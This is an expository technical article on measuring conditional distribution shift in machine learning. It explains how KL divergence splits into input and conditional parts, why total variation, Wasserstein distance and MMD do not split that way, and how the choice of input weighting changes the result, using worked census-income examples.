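# Measuring conditional distribution shift, and how it differs from measuring shift in the joint distribution

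## What can shift between training and deployment

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a statistical model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Machine learning usually assumes there is no shift, so a model's error on new examples from the training population is used to estimate its error in deployment. In practice, a hospital or lender often trains a model on records from last year or from another region, and the error can then rise even though the model itself has not changed.

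Income prediction is a standard test case. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, built the task from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. A model uses ten features of a person, including age and sex, to predict whether that person earns more than $50,000. The data cover people over 16 who usually worked at least one hour a week and earned at least $100. Each of the fifty states and Puerto Rico has a separate dataset, so a researcher can train a model in one place and test it in another. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, trained on data from 20,000 Californians and applied the result in South Dakota and Puerto Rico.

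A model trained to predict income in California can go wrong in South Dakota for two different reasons. South Dakota may have a different mix of people, such as more farmers or fewer graduates. Or people of the same age, schooling, occupation and working hours may earn less there than in California, because pay also depends on the local economy, which the survey features mostly leave out. If only the mix has changed, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, suggest reweighting the California records to resemble the South Dakota population. If similar people have different outcomes in the two states, the California records may be of little use, and the modeller may have to collect new labels or find more features.

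Knowing which states are being compared isn't enough to tell which of the two kinds of shift applies. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) uses the state-to-state income data as a stress test and treats it as unclear in advance which model of shift will fit. Often both kinds occur at once, as between New York and South Dakota, the pair used in the income experiment in *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024).

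### Two ways to split a joint distribution

Here x denotes the inputs and y the label. The source P is the distribution of pairs (x, y) the model learned from, and the target Q is the distribution of these pairs in deployment. Both are joint distributions, which assign a probability to every combination of input and label. The input marginal, P_X or Q_X, is the distribution of x alone. The conditional distribution p(y|x) gives the probability of each label among cases with input x. Lowercase p and q denote probabilities (or densities) in the source and the target.

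Any joint distribution factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

The left-hand factorization corresponds to drawing a person and then that person's income class, and the right-hand one to drawing an income class and then a person from it. Both identities hold for every distribution, regardless of the causal relationship between the variables.

In this example with invented numbers, x = 1 means that a person has a degree, and y = 1 means that the person earns more than $50,000.

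| Person | Source P | Target Q |
|---|---|---|
| no degree, lower income (x = 0, y = 0) | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| no degree, higher income (x = 0, y = 1) | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| degree, lower income (x = 1, y = 0) | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| degree, higher income (x = 1, y = 1) | 0.35 | 0.40 |

Under the first factorisation, both p(x) and p(y|x) change. The share of graduates rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and graduates' chance of a higher income falls from 0.7 to 0.5, while that of non-graduates stays at 0.1. Under the second factorisation, the same shift is almost entirely in p(x|y), because p(y), the frequency of higher incomes, rises only from 0.40 to 0.42. For instance, the share of graduates among people with lower incomes rises from 25% to 69%.

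Under covariate shift, the input marginal changes but the conditional stays the same, so q(x) ≠ p(x) for some x, but q(y|x) = p(y|x). In the example, this would mean that 80% of the target population were graduates and 70% of those graduates still earned well, and the frequency of higher incomes would have risen to 0.58. Label shift is the equivalent for the second factorisation, with q(y) ≠ p(y) but q(x|y) = p(x|y). The usual setting is medical diagnosis, where an epidemic makes a disease more common but the patients who have it show the same symptoms as before.

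Conditional shift means that q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x) for at least some inputs, whether or not the input marginal also changes. The two conditionals can only be compared at inputs that occur in both domains, because a conditional has no definite value at an input that never occurs in its domain. Covariate shift rules out conditional shift, but label shift normally causes it, because a change in p(y) alone normally changes p(y|x) by Bayes' rule.

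A change confined to one factor of the first split tends to change both factors of the second. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, give the example of a factory that makes two products in equal numbers, each with a defect rate of 10%. The factory then halves the defect rate of one product, which changes p(y|x) but not p(x). The overall defect rate falls, which changes p(y), and the improved product's share of defects drops from a half to a third, which changes p(x|y).

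What makes p(y|x) move? Sometimes a rule changes. Webb and colleagues mention tax law, which decides which taxpayers count as compliant, and Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, points to new guidelines for the people who label the data. In tables of personal records Liu and colleagues suspect a more ordinary cause, a missing variable. Let c be something that the data do not record. Then

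p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) p(y|x, c), summed over the values of c.

Suppose c is smoking, and among patients with the same recorded features x, a disease strikes 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers in every region. In a region where a fifth of these patients smoke, 8% get the disease; in a region where two fifths smoke, 11% do. So p(y|x) differs between the regions even though the biology is the same. If the records had included smoking, this would have been a covariate shift. Whether a shift is conditional therefore depends on what x contains. For the same reason, Liu and colleagues expect less conditional shift in image classification, unless the labels are very noisy, because the person who labelled each image saw the same pixels that the model receives.

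### What authors call these shifts

Researchers have long used these terms inconsistently. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) collected the definitions then in use and found one paper that used "covariate shift" for a change in p(y|x), the opposite of the usual sense. They propose definitions based on causal direction, keeping "covariate shift" for problems in which the inputs determine the label, such as card fraud, and "prior probability shift", their name for label shift, for problems in which the label determines the inputs, such as disease and symptoms. Webb and colleagues object that real inputs are usually a mixture of causes and effects of the label, and that many learning systems use only the correlation. The definitions above follow Webb and colleagues and don't require a particular causal direction.

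The terms "concept shift" and "concept drift" need the most care because papers define them differently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues define concept shift, in problems like fraud detection, as a change in p(y|x) while p(x) stays fixed. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) defines "concept drift" the same way. *Frouros* (2022), which describes a software library for drift detection, drops the condition on p(x), making concept drift the same as conditional shift. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, also use "concept shift" for the change in p(y|x). But Webb and colleagues call any change in the joint distribution concept drift, and call a change in p(y|x) "class drift". The survey *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) also uses the broad sense, because a growing number of publications do. "Conditional shift" is ambiguous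 too. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, use it for a change in either p(x|y) (type 1) or p(y|x) (type 2).

Some of this disagreement goes beyond terminology. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside the case in which p(x) and p(y|x) change together because they considered it rarer than the others and, at the time, impossible to solve. The shift between New York and South Dakota is an example of this case.

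### Measures of difference, and risk

Researchers have borrowed many measures of distance between distributions to quantify how large a shift is. *Domain Divergences* (Ramesh Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020) compares twelve in language processing alone. Four of these measures matter most for conditional shift, along with the density ratio and the notion of risk. In the formulas, z stands for an input, a label or an input-label pair, and the sums become integrals for continuous quantities. A divergence is faithful if it equals zero exactly when the two distributions are equal.

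The density ratio q(z)/p(z) is how many times as likely a point z is in the target as in the source. In the example, it is 0.4 for people without a degree and 1.6 for graduates. Weighting by this ratio turns source averages into target averages, E_Q[g(z)] = E_P[g(z) q(z)/p(z)], provided that the source can produce every point that the target can. Tasche (2026) notes in *Factorizable joint shift revisited* that many authors call the ratios importance weights for this reason.

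Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the target's average of the logarithm of that ratio:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ q(z) ln( q(z) / p(z) )

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Swapping P and Q generally changes its value, and it is infinite if the target contains points that the source never produces. Maia Polo and colleagues put the target first, as we do here, so that the regions with the most target data get the most weight. For the two joint distributions in the table, the divergence is 0.26.

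Total variation adds up the absolute differences and halves the sum:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|

The total variation distance runs from 0 to 1 and equals the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event. Equivalently, it measures how well the best test can tell P and Q apart from a single draw. In the example it is 0.30. The factor ½ follows *Information and Coding Theory* (Tulsiani, 2025). *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) omits it, so its version runs from 0 to 2. Anyone copying a bound between papers has to check which version the bound assumes.

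KL and total variation take no account of how far apart two points are. The Wasserstein distance does. It treats P as a heap of earth and asks for the cheapest way to reshape it into Q, where the cost is mass times distance:

W₁(P, Q) = min E[ d(z, z′) ], over all ways of pairing a z from P with a z′ from Q

It stays finite even when the two distributions have no point in common, but its value depends on the distance d the user picks. If d counts the entries (degree, income) in which two people differ, its value in the example is 0.32.

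Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) works from a kernel k(z, z′), a function that scores how similar two points are. It compares the similarity within each domain with the similarity across them:

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(u, u′)] − 2 E[k(z, u)]

Here z and z′ are independent draws from P, and u and u′ from Q. Equivalently, the kernel determines a class of functions, and MMD is the largest difference between the two domains in the mean of any function in that class. The kernel also determines whether MMD is faithful. With a crude kernel that scores 1 for identical points and 0 otherwise, the example gives 0.37.

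Unlike the quantities above, risk depends on a model f. A loss ℓ(y, f(x)) is the penalty for predicting f(x) when the label is y, and the risk of f is its expected loss, E_P[ℓ(y, f(x))] in the source and E_Q[ℓ(y, f(x))] in the target. The conditional risk, R_P(x) or R_Q(x), is the expected loss among cases with input x, and the risk is its average over the input marginal. For example, a model could predict a higher income for graduates and a lower one for everyone else, with a loss of 1 for each mistake. In the source, it errs on 10% of non-graduates and 30% of graduates, so its risk is 0.20. In the target, it errs on 10% of non-graduates and 50% of graduates, and 80% of people are graduates, so its risk is 0.42.

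The error has more than doubled, partly because the mix of people changed and partly because graduates' pay changed. The distance between the input marginals cannot separate these two causes, since it would be the same if graduates' pay had never changed. Either change affects the distance between the joint distributions, so that distance alone cannot be used to tell which one occurred.

A larger change in p(y|x) does not necessarily mean a worse model. Suppose that nine in ten graduates in the target earned well, instead of five in ten. The KL divergence from the source, where seven in ten earned well, would be larger (0.12 against 0.09), but the model's error among graduates would fall from 30% in the source to 10% in the target.

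Oda frames the measurement problem as how much information the label adds about which dataset a case came from, once the inputs are known. Anyone who deploys a model needs to know this, and also how much of the difference between two joint distributions lies in p(y|x) and whether that part predicts failure.

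## How a joint divergence splits into an input part and a conditional part

The KL divergence between two joint distributions is the sum of an input part, which compares the two input marginals, and a conditional part, which compares the two versions of p(y|x). The conditional part therefore measures exactly how much of the joint shift lies in p(y|x). Total variation, the Wasserstein distance and MMD do not split into a sum in this way. The Wasserstein distance and MMD between the joint distributions can even be close to zero when every label has changed.

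### The chain rule

The derivation starts from the density ratio. Both joint distributions factor into an input marginal and a conditional, so their ratio factors too:

q(x, y) / p(x, y) = [ q(x) / p(x) ] × [ q(y|x) / p(y|x) ]

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The KL divergence is the target's average of this logarithm, so it also becomes a sum:

KL(Q_XY‖P_XY) = Σ q(x, y) ln( q(x)/p(x) ) + Σ q(x, y) ln( q(y|x)/p(y|x) )

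In the first sum the logarithm does not depend on y. Adding q(x, y) over all labels gives q(x), and what remains is the KL divergence between the input marginals. In the second sum, q(x, y) equals q(x) q(y|x). Summing over the labels first gives, at each x, the KL divergence between the two conditionals at that x, and q(x) then weights the results. The chain rule follows:

KL(Q_XY‖P_XY) = KL(Q_X‖P_X) + Σ q(x) KL(Q_Y|x‖P_Y|x)

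Neither term can be negative, so neither can exceed the joint divergence. The conditional part is zero exactly when the two conditionals agree at every input that the target produces. It averages over the target's inputs because Q comes first in KL(Q‖P). KL(P‖Q) would average over the source's inputs, and other weightings are possible. As before, the source must be able to produce every pair that the target can.

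The conditional part is itself a KL divergence between two joint distributions, the target and a hybrid that takes its inputs from the target and its labels from the source's p(y|x). Both have the same input marginal, so they can differ only in p(y|x).

*The Conditional Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence with Applications to Time-Series Data* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes KL as the most natural choice for comparing conditionals. The chain rule can also be used to estimate the conditional part by subtracting an estimate of the input part from an estimate of the joint divergence, although estimation in the joint space gets harder as the number of dimensions grows.

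A simpler version of the degree-and-income example shows the two parts separately. In the source, half the people have a degree, and 90% of graduates have a higher income, compared with 10% of non-graduates. The model predicts a higher income for graduates and a lower one for non-graduates (y = x), so it is wrong for 10% of people. Target A changes only the share of graduates, while target B changes only the graduates' chance of a higher income.

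| | Source | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of graduates, q(x = 1) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Non-graduates' chance of a higher income | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Graduates' chance of a higher income | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Joint KL from the source | 0 | 0.368 | 0.255 |
| Input part | 0 | 0.368 | 0 |
| Conditional part | 0 | 0 | 0.255 |
| Joint total variation from the source | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
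| Error of the model y = x | 10% | 10% | 30% |

For Target A, the input part is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368. For Target B, the two conditionals differ only among graduates, where their divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.511. Graduates make up half the target, so the conditional part is 0.255.

Target A is further from the source than Target B by both joint measures, but the model is as accurate on Target A as on the source. On Target B its error triples, so someone who ranked the targets by joint divergence would be more concerned about Target A even though the model does worse on Target B.

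Maia Polo and colleagues note that the same joint divergence also splits into a part for p(y) and a part for p(x|y). These parts are 0.082 and 0.173 for Target B, and 0.222 and 0.146 for Target A. Neither shift is confined to one part any longer, so the size of a part does not by itself identify the cause of the shift.

### The conditional part as regret

The conditional part also measures a loss in prediction. Log loss is the penalty −ln r(y|x), where r(y|x) is the probability that a predictor gave to the label that occurred. Under this loss the best predictor for the source is p(y|x) itself, and the best predictor for the target is q(y|x). The regret of the source's best predictor in the target is the difference between their average losses there:

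E_Q[ −ln p(y|x) ] − E_Q[ −ln q(y|x) ] = E_Q[ ln( q(y|x)/p(y|x) ) ]

The right-hand side is the conditional part of the chain rule, so the conditional KL divergence equals the extra log loss in the target from using the source's p(y|x) instead of the target's own.

Loss can rise because of regret, but also because the labels have become harder to predict, so that even the best predictor for the target does worse than the best predictor for the source did. In Target B, the log loss of the source's best predictor rises from 0.325 to 0.765. Regret accounts for 0.255 of this rise. Another 0.184 comes from noisier labels, because a graduate is now equally likely to be in either income class.

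The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability of y = 1 and the outcome (0 or 1), has a similar identity. Write a(x) for the source's p(y=1|x) and b(x) for the target's q(y=1|x). At a given x, the outcome differs from a(x) by (y − b(x)) + (b(x) − a(x)). When this sum is squared and averaged over the target's labels, the cross term vanishes, because y averages to b(x). What remains is

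E_Q[ (y − a(x))² ] = E_Q[ (y − b(x))² ] + Σ q(x) (b(x) − a(x))²

The last term, the regret, plays the same role as the conditional KL divergence but uses a squared difference of probabilities instead of a log ratio. Unlike the KL divergence, it cannot exceed 1.

How much of the damage counts as regret depends on the loss. The table compares three losses for Target B, using the source's best predictor for each loss. For the error rate, that predictor is the rule y = x.

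| Loss | In the source | In Target B | Rise from noisier labels | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.325 | 0.765 | 0.184 | 0.255 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Error rate | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |

No rule can classify graduates in Target B with less than 50% error, so the old rule is still as good as any. Retraining on labels from Target B would correct the predicted probabilities and lower the log loss to 0.509, but the error rate would stay at 30% unless the modeller found better features.

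Log loss, like the error rate earlier, can fall even though p(y|x) has changed. If the graduates' chance of a higher income rose to 0.99, the regret would be 0.036, but the log loss of the source's best predictor would drop from 0.325 to 0.226.

Conversely, the error rate can change even when the conditional part is zero. The error stays at 10% in Target A because the source happens to be equally noisy in both groups. In the earlier version of the example, where graduates were the noisier group, raising their share from 50% to 80% with p(y|x) fixed would raise the error from 20% to 26% with no regret.

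A trained model only approximates p(y|x). The regret of a predictor r in the target is the average over Q_X of KL(Q_Y|x‖R_Y|x), where R_Y|x is the distribution r predicts at x. If r fits badly at inputs that are rare in the source and common in the target, its regret can grow even when p(y|x) has not changed. The conditional part equals the regret of an ideal source model, and a trained model may have lower or higher regret.

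### The same split with a domain label

A symmetric version of the chain rule treats the domain itself as a random variable D. Pool the records from both domains, with a fraction π from the target, and let M be the pooled distribution. The mutual information between a record and its domain is the average divergence of the two domains from the pool:

I(X,Y; D) = π KL(Q_XY‖M_XY) + (1 − π) KL(P_XY‖M_XY)

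Applying the chain rule to both divergences and collecting the terms gives

I(X,Y; D) = I(X; D) + I(Y; D|X)

The last term measures how much the label tells us about a record's domain beyond what the inputs tell us, which is how Oda frames the measurement problem. In *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021) call the first term on the right covariate shift and the second concept shift, their name for conditional shift. With equal numbers of records from each domain, the two terms are 0.102 and 0 for Target A, and 0 and 0.051 for Target B.

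These values are always finite, and with equal shares they cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.693. But they depend on each domain's share of the collected records. With nine source records for every target record, the value for Target B falls from 0.051 to 0.022, although neither domain has changed.

The mutual-information form also sets a floor for any predictor that has to serve both domains. Let r be such a predictor. At each x, the log ratio between a domain's conditional and r is the log ratio between that conditional and the pooled one, plus the log ratio between the pooled conditional and r. Averaging over the pool gives

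average regret of r = I(Y; D|X) + average of KL(M_Y|x‖R_Y|x)

The second term cannot be negative, so the average regret is at least I(Y; D|X). *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) proves this inequality for any number of domains. Federici and colleagues give a version for two domains, in which the sum of the training and test regrets is at least I(Y; D|X)/(1 − α), where α is the smaller domain's share of the pool.

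In the example with Target B and equal shares, the predictor with the lowest possible average regret gives graduates a 0.7 chance of a higher income, halfway between the probabilities in the two domains. Its regret is 0.058 in the source and 0.044 in the target, an average of 0.051. The source's best predictor has no regret in the source and 0.255 in the target, an average of 0.128.

Both papers conclude that a model that fits the training data well must have positive test error or risk under conditional shift. They use "error" to mean regret in log loss, and the conclusion does not carry over to classification mistakes. In Target B, for example, the rule y = x has no regret in error rate in either domain.

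Federici and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts cholesterol from blood pressure, trained on people selected for complaining of chest pain. The selected group has higher cholesterol at any given blood pressure, so the model overestimates cholesterol for everyone else. They also show that adding a feature can create conditional shift. In their second example, which splits the features into x₁ and x₂, there is no conditional shift with x₁ alone, but there can be some with both parts and more with x₂ alone. In the smoking example the extra feature removed the conditional shift, so recording more about each person can make p(y|x) more or less stable.

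### Total variation: no exact split, but a bound

For total variation, subtracting the input distance from the joint distance does not reliably measure the conditional shift. Suppose both changes happen at once, so that 90% of the target population are graduates and only half of those graduates have a higher income. The model's error is 46%. The total variation between source and target is 0.4 for both the joint distributions and the input marginals. Subtraction therefore gives a conditional part of zero, even though the graduates' chance of a higher income has fallen from 0.9 to 0.5.

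This happens because two changes cancel out. There are more graduates, but a smaller share of them have a higher income, so graduates with a higher income make up 45% of the population both before and after. Total variation compares the probabilities of whole pairs, so this pair adds nothing to it. KL measures the two changes separately, and the joint divergence of 0.828 is the sum of 0.368 for the inputs and 0.460 for the conditional.

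A small joint total variation does still limit the conditional shift. Let C be the average over the target's inputs of the total variation between the two conditionals:

C = ½ Σ q(x) |q(y|x) − p(y|x)|, summed over x and y

To compare C with the joint distance, add and subtract p(x, y) inside the absolute value:

q(x) q(y|x) − q(x) p(y|x) = [ q(x, y) − p(x, y) ] + [ p(x) − q(x) ] p(y|x)

The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. Summed over all pairs and halved, the first bracket gives the joint total variation. The second gives the total variation between the input marginals, because p(y|x) sums to 1 over the labels. Hence

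C ≤ TV(P_XY, Q_XY) + TV(P_X, Q_X) ≤ 2 TV(P_XY, Q_XY)

The last step holds because every event about x alone is also an event about the pair (x, y), so the largest gap between the input marginals cannot exceed the largest gap between the joint distributions.

The factor of 2 cannot be improved. Suppose half the people in the source are graduates, all with lower incomes, and 1% of the population are non-graduates with higher incomes. In the target, that 1% have obtained degrees and nothing else has changed. The joint total variation is only 0.01, but the conditional distribution of income has changed in both groups, because non-graduates no longer include any high earners and graduates now do. The weighted conditional distance C is 0.0198, almost twice the joint distance.

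No multiple of C bounds the joint distance from above, since in Target A the joint distance is 0.4 and C is zero. But if the two input marginals are equal, the joint distance equals C, as in Target B, where both are 0.2.

### Wasserstein distance and the swapped labels

Even the one-sided guarantee fails with the Wasserstein distance. For example, suppose two inputs are a small distance e apart, and each has probability one half in both domains. In the source, the first input always has label 0 and the second always has label 1, while in the target the labels are swapped. A model that predicts every source label correctly would get every target label wrong.

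There are two ways to turn the source into the target. One keeps every case at its input and flips its label, a distance of 1 per case. The other keeps every label and moves each case to the other input, a distance of e. When e is below 1, the second distance is shorter, so the joint Wasserstein distance is e. The distance between the source and target conditionals is 1 at both inputs, so the average is also 1. As the inputs approach each other, the joint distance goes to zero while the conditional distance stays at 1. Joint total variation and joint KL ignore distance, so for any e above zero, total variation is 1 and KL is infinite.

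This problem affects generative modelling, where researchers train a network to produce, say, plausible images given a blurred measurement. They often make the network's joint distribution of measurements and images close to the true one, hoping that the conditionals will be close too. Chemseddine, Hagemann and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Wasserstein Distances with Applications in Bayesian OT Flow Matching*, point out that the chain rule justifies this for KL but that no similar result holds for Wasserstein distance. An earlier paper had claimed that the joint Wasserstein-1 distance equals the average conditional one, but Chemseddine and colleagues show that the joint distance is only a lower bound on that average, and give a counterexample to equality.

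The conditional distance can exceed any fixed multiple of the joint distance. Kerrigan, Migliorini and Smyth (2024) prove this in *Dynamical Conditional Optimal Transport through Simulation-Free Flows* with the same kind of swap, but they keep the two inputs fixed and move the two outcomes steadily further apart. The conditional distance then grows without limit, while the joint distance never exceeds the distance between the inputs.

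A gap also appears in less contrived cases. Kerrigan and colleagues compare two Gaussian distributions of a pair (x, y), in both of which x and y have mean 0 and variance 1. In one the two variables are independent, and in the other they have correlation ρ. Using Wasserstein-2, the variant that averages squared distances, the squared distances are

conditional: 2(1 − √(1 − ρ²))

joint: 2(2 − √(1 − ρ) − √(1 + ρ))

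At ρ = 0.9 these are 1.13 and 0.61. The joint distance is smaller because the optimal transport plan moves probability along x as well as y, whereas comparing conditionals requires holding x fixed.

One remedy is to forbid plans that change x. Chemseddine and colleagues prove that the minimum transport objective over the remaining plans equals the average of the conditional distances (each raised to the power p for the Wasserstein-p distance). In *Adversarial training for predictive tasks*, Lesieur, Messud and colleagues (2020) obtain the same quantity as a limit by dividing distances between inputs by a number σ and letting σ shrink, which penalizes movement between inputs more and more heavily. In the swapped example, the joint distance becomes the smaller of e/σ and 1, so it equals 1 once σ is no larger than e.

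Both remedies require equal input marginals. If the target has a larger share of graduates than the source, some probability has to move from one input to another, so no restricted plan exists. When the marginals differ, one must first choose a common weighting of the inputs, for instance by comparing the target with a hybrid that combines the target's inputs with the source's p(y|x).

### MMD, and what smoothness restores

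MMD with a smooth kernel behaves much like the Wasserstein distance here. Suppose the kernel scores two cases with the same label as exp(−(x − x′)²/2) and two cases with different labels as 0. In the swapped example, each domain's average similarity to itself is ½, and the average similarity across the domains is ½ exp(−e²/2). So

MMD² = ½ + ½ − exp(−e²/2) = 1 − exp(−e²/2) ≈ e²/2 for small e

At e = 0.1 the joint MMD is 0.07, while the MMD between the two conditionals is 1.41 at either input. The inputs are so close together that they are almost identical under the kernel. Both domains have one case with label 0 and one with label 1, so the joint MMD is small, because it hardly depends on which input has which label.

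A smooth kernel does worse than this for some distributions. *Controlling Wasserstein Distances by Kernel Norms with Application to Compressive Statistical Learning* (2021) constructs pairs of distributions on points whose spacing is proportional to e. If the kernel has k derivatives at zero, the MMD shrinks at least as fast as e to the power k/2, while the Wasserstein distance shrinks only in proportion to e. Kernels that are not smooth at zero also have this problem. *Posterior Sampling Based on Gradient Flows of the MMD* (Hagemann, Hertrich and colleagues, 2023) uses the negative distance kernel, −‖z − z′‖. With this kernel, twice the squared MMD (in the paper's scaling) is at most the Wasserstein-1 distance, so the MMD is close to zero whenever the joint Wasserstein distance is.

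The swap works because p(y|x) jumps from 0 to 1 over a tiny distance. To rule that out, one can assume a Lipschitz condition, under which moving from x to x′ changes the conditional by at most L times the distance between them. *Lipschitz continuity of probability kernels in the optimal transport framework* (2020) studies general circumstances in which a conditional distribution satisfies this condition, with the change measured by Wasserstein distance or total variation.

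For a binary label the condition gives a usable bound by a short argument. Suppose that a(x) and b(x), the source's and target's chances of y = 1, both satisfy the condition with the same L across all inputs in either domain. Let g(x) = b(x) − a(x), and consider the function

h(x, y) = g(x) (y − a(x))

In the source, y averages to a(x) at each input, so h averages to zero. In the target, y averages to b(x), so the average of h is the average of g(x)² over the target's inputs. The function h changes by at most 1 per unit of y and by at most 3L per unit of x. A standard duality result states that the averages of a function under two distributions differ by at most its steepness times their Wasserstein-1 distance. With distance measured as |x − x′| + |y − y′|, it follows that

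Σ q(x) (b(x) − a(x))² ≤ max(1, 3L) · W₁(P_XY, Q_XY)

The left-hand side is the Brier regret of the source's best predictor. If both conditionals are smooth, a small joint Wasserstein distance therefore guarantees a small regret, even when the input marginals differ. For the swapped labels, L must be at least 1/e, so the bound is at least 3. This tells us nothing, because a Brier regret can never exceed 1. The smoothness assumption covers the target's conditional as well as the source's, so source data alone cannot justify it.

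Hagemann and colleagues prove a result of this kind for continuous outcomes and their MMD, also using the difference between the conditionals as a test function. Both domains must have the same input marginal, all values must lie in a bounded region, and the conditional densities at two inputs may differ by at most a constant times the square root of the distance between those inputs. The average conditional MMD is then at most a constant times the joint MMD raised to the power 1/(4(d + n + 1)), for n input dimensions and d outcome dimensions.

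That exponent is very small. With one input and one outcome it is 1/12, so halving the bound requires a joint MMD 4,096 times smaller. With ten inputs, as many as in the income task, it is 1/48. The theorem shows that the conditional distance goes to zero as the joint one does, but the bound is too loose to be much use at joint distances measured in practice. The theorem also requires the bounded region. In their counterexample, inputs lie near 0 or 1, outcomes lie near 0 or m, and the two distributions swap which outcome goes with which input. The joint MMD stays below 0.71 for every m, while the conditional MMD grows roughly as the square root of m.

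In *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to avoid assuming smoothness. They want prediction sets that contain the true label with a stated probability at each input, and they bound the loss of coverage under shift by the joint Wasserstein distance. Their theorem replaces the smoothness assumption with a condition on the optimal transport plan. The condition is that the conditional distance, averaged over the target's inputs, is at most η times its sum over only the probability that the plan leaves at its original input. The theorem states that the average conditional distance is then at most η times the joint distance.

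Completely swapped labels violate the condition, because the optimal transport plan leaves nothing in place. But a slightly noisier swap satisfies the condition, and the theorem's conclusion can still be false. Suppose the chance of label 1 is 0.1 at the first input and 0.9 at the second, and the target exchanges these two chances. The optimal plan leaves a fifth of the probability where it was, so the condition holds with η = 5. The average conditional distance is 0.8 and the joint distance is 0.8e, so the theorem would require 0.8 ≤ 4e, which is false whenever e is below 0.2. The theorem is stated for unequal input marginals, but it still fails if the marginals in this example are made slightly unequal. It fails because the probability that stays at an input need not have the same mix of labels as that input as a whole. Here, the probability that stays consists of the cases whose labels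 already match the target, and the plan moves the rest a distance e to the other input.

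## Which inputs count, and what happens where the domains do not overlap

The chain rule separates the change in p(y|x) from the change in the input marginal, but the conditional part is still an average over inputs, so some input marginal has to come back as the weights. In general, a conditional divergence has the form

Σ w(x) D(Q_Y|x, P_Y|x)

where D is a divergence between two label distributions and w is the weighting distribution. The KL chain rule uses w(x) = q(x). Other choices can change the result severalfold. And if an input occurs in only one of the domains, its term in the sum has no definite value.

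### Four ways to weight the inputs

Target C shows how much the weights matter. It has the same p(y|x) as Target B, but only 10% of its people are graduates, a fifth of the share in Target B. Half of the graduates have a higher income, while non-graduates' chance of a higher income is 0.1, as in the source. The divergence from the source is therefore the same as for Target B, 0.511 among graduates and zero among non-graduates, so the average is 0.511 times the weight on graduates.

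| Weighting distribution | Weight on graduates | Conditional KL |
|---|---|---|
| Target, q(x) | 0.10 | 0.051 |
| Source, p(x) | 0.50 | 0.255 |
| Shared, proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)) | 0.21 | 0.105 |
| Equal weight on every x | 0.50 | 0.255 |

Weighting inputs by their frequency in the target gives the regret of the source's best predictor in deployment. This regret is small in Target C because few people there are graduates. For the same reason, the model y = x is wrong on 14% of cases in Target C, compared with 30% in Target B.

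Source weights measure how much the labels would change if the training population followed the target's p(y|x). They suit comparisons of several targets with one source, because the value does not depend on how common each input is in the target. Targets B and C both get 0.255. The conditional part of KL(P‖Q) also averages over the source's inputs, but it swaps the arguments of the divergence at each input, which gives 0.184 for Target C.

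Equal weights suit someone who wants to know whether p(y|x) has changed for any kind of person, however rare. They match the source weights here only because half the source are graduates. However, equal weights depend on how the data are coded. If the survey split non-graduates into three groups by years of schooling, the weight on graduates would fall from a half to a quarter, and the divergence from 0.255 to 0.128. The same problem arises with a continuous input such as income, because weighting all incomes equally gives a different weighting from weighting all log incomes equally.

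The shared distribution concentrates on inputs that are common in both domains. Cai and colleagues, who use it to explain drops in a model's performance, define it as

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

For Target C, this gives weights of 0.5 × 0.1/0.6 = 0.083 for graduates and 0.5 × 0.9/1.4 = 0.321 for non-graduates, or 0.21 and 0.79 after rescaling to sum to 1. The resulting average measures how much p(y|x) differs between the domains among people who are reasonably common in both.

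A classifier trained on equal numbers of records from the two domains can supply these weights. It learns to predict from x which domain a record came from, and its ideal output is the probability that the record is from the target, q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). Weighting each source record by this probability, and each target record by one minus it, gives both samples the shared distribution. No weight exceeds 1 before rescaling, whereas the density ratio q(x)/p(x) can be very large at inputs that are rare in the source.

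Statisticians face the same choice when they compare treated patients with untreated ones. In *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2014) treat the two groups, their combination and their overlap as different populations, each with its own average difference in outcomes. When the groups are the same size, the overlap population is the shared distribution described above. They prove that if outcomes are equally noisy in both groups, weighting to the overlap population gives the most precise large-sample estimate of any weighting that makes the groups comparable. But they also stress that scientific and policy considerations can matter as much as precision when choosing a population.

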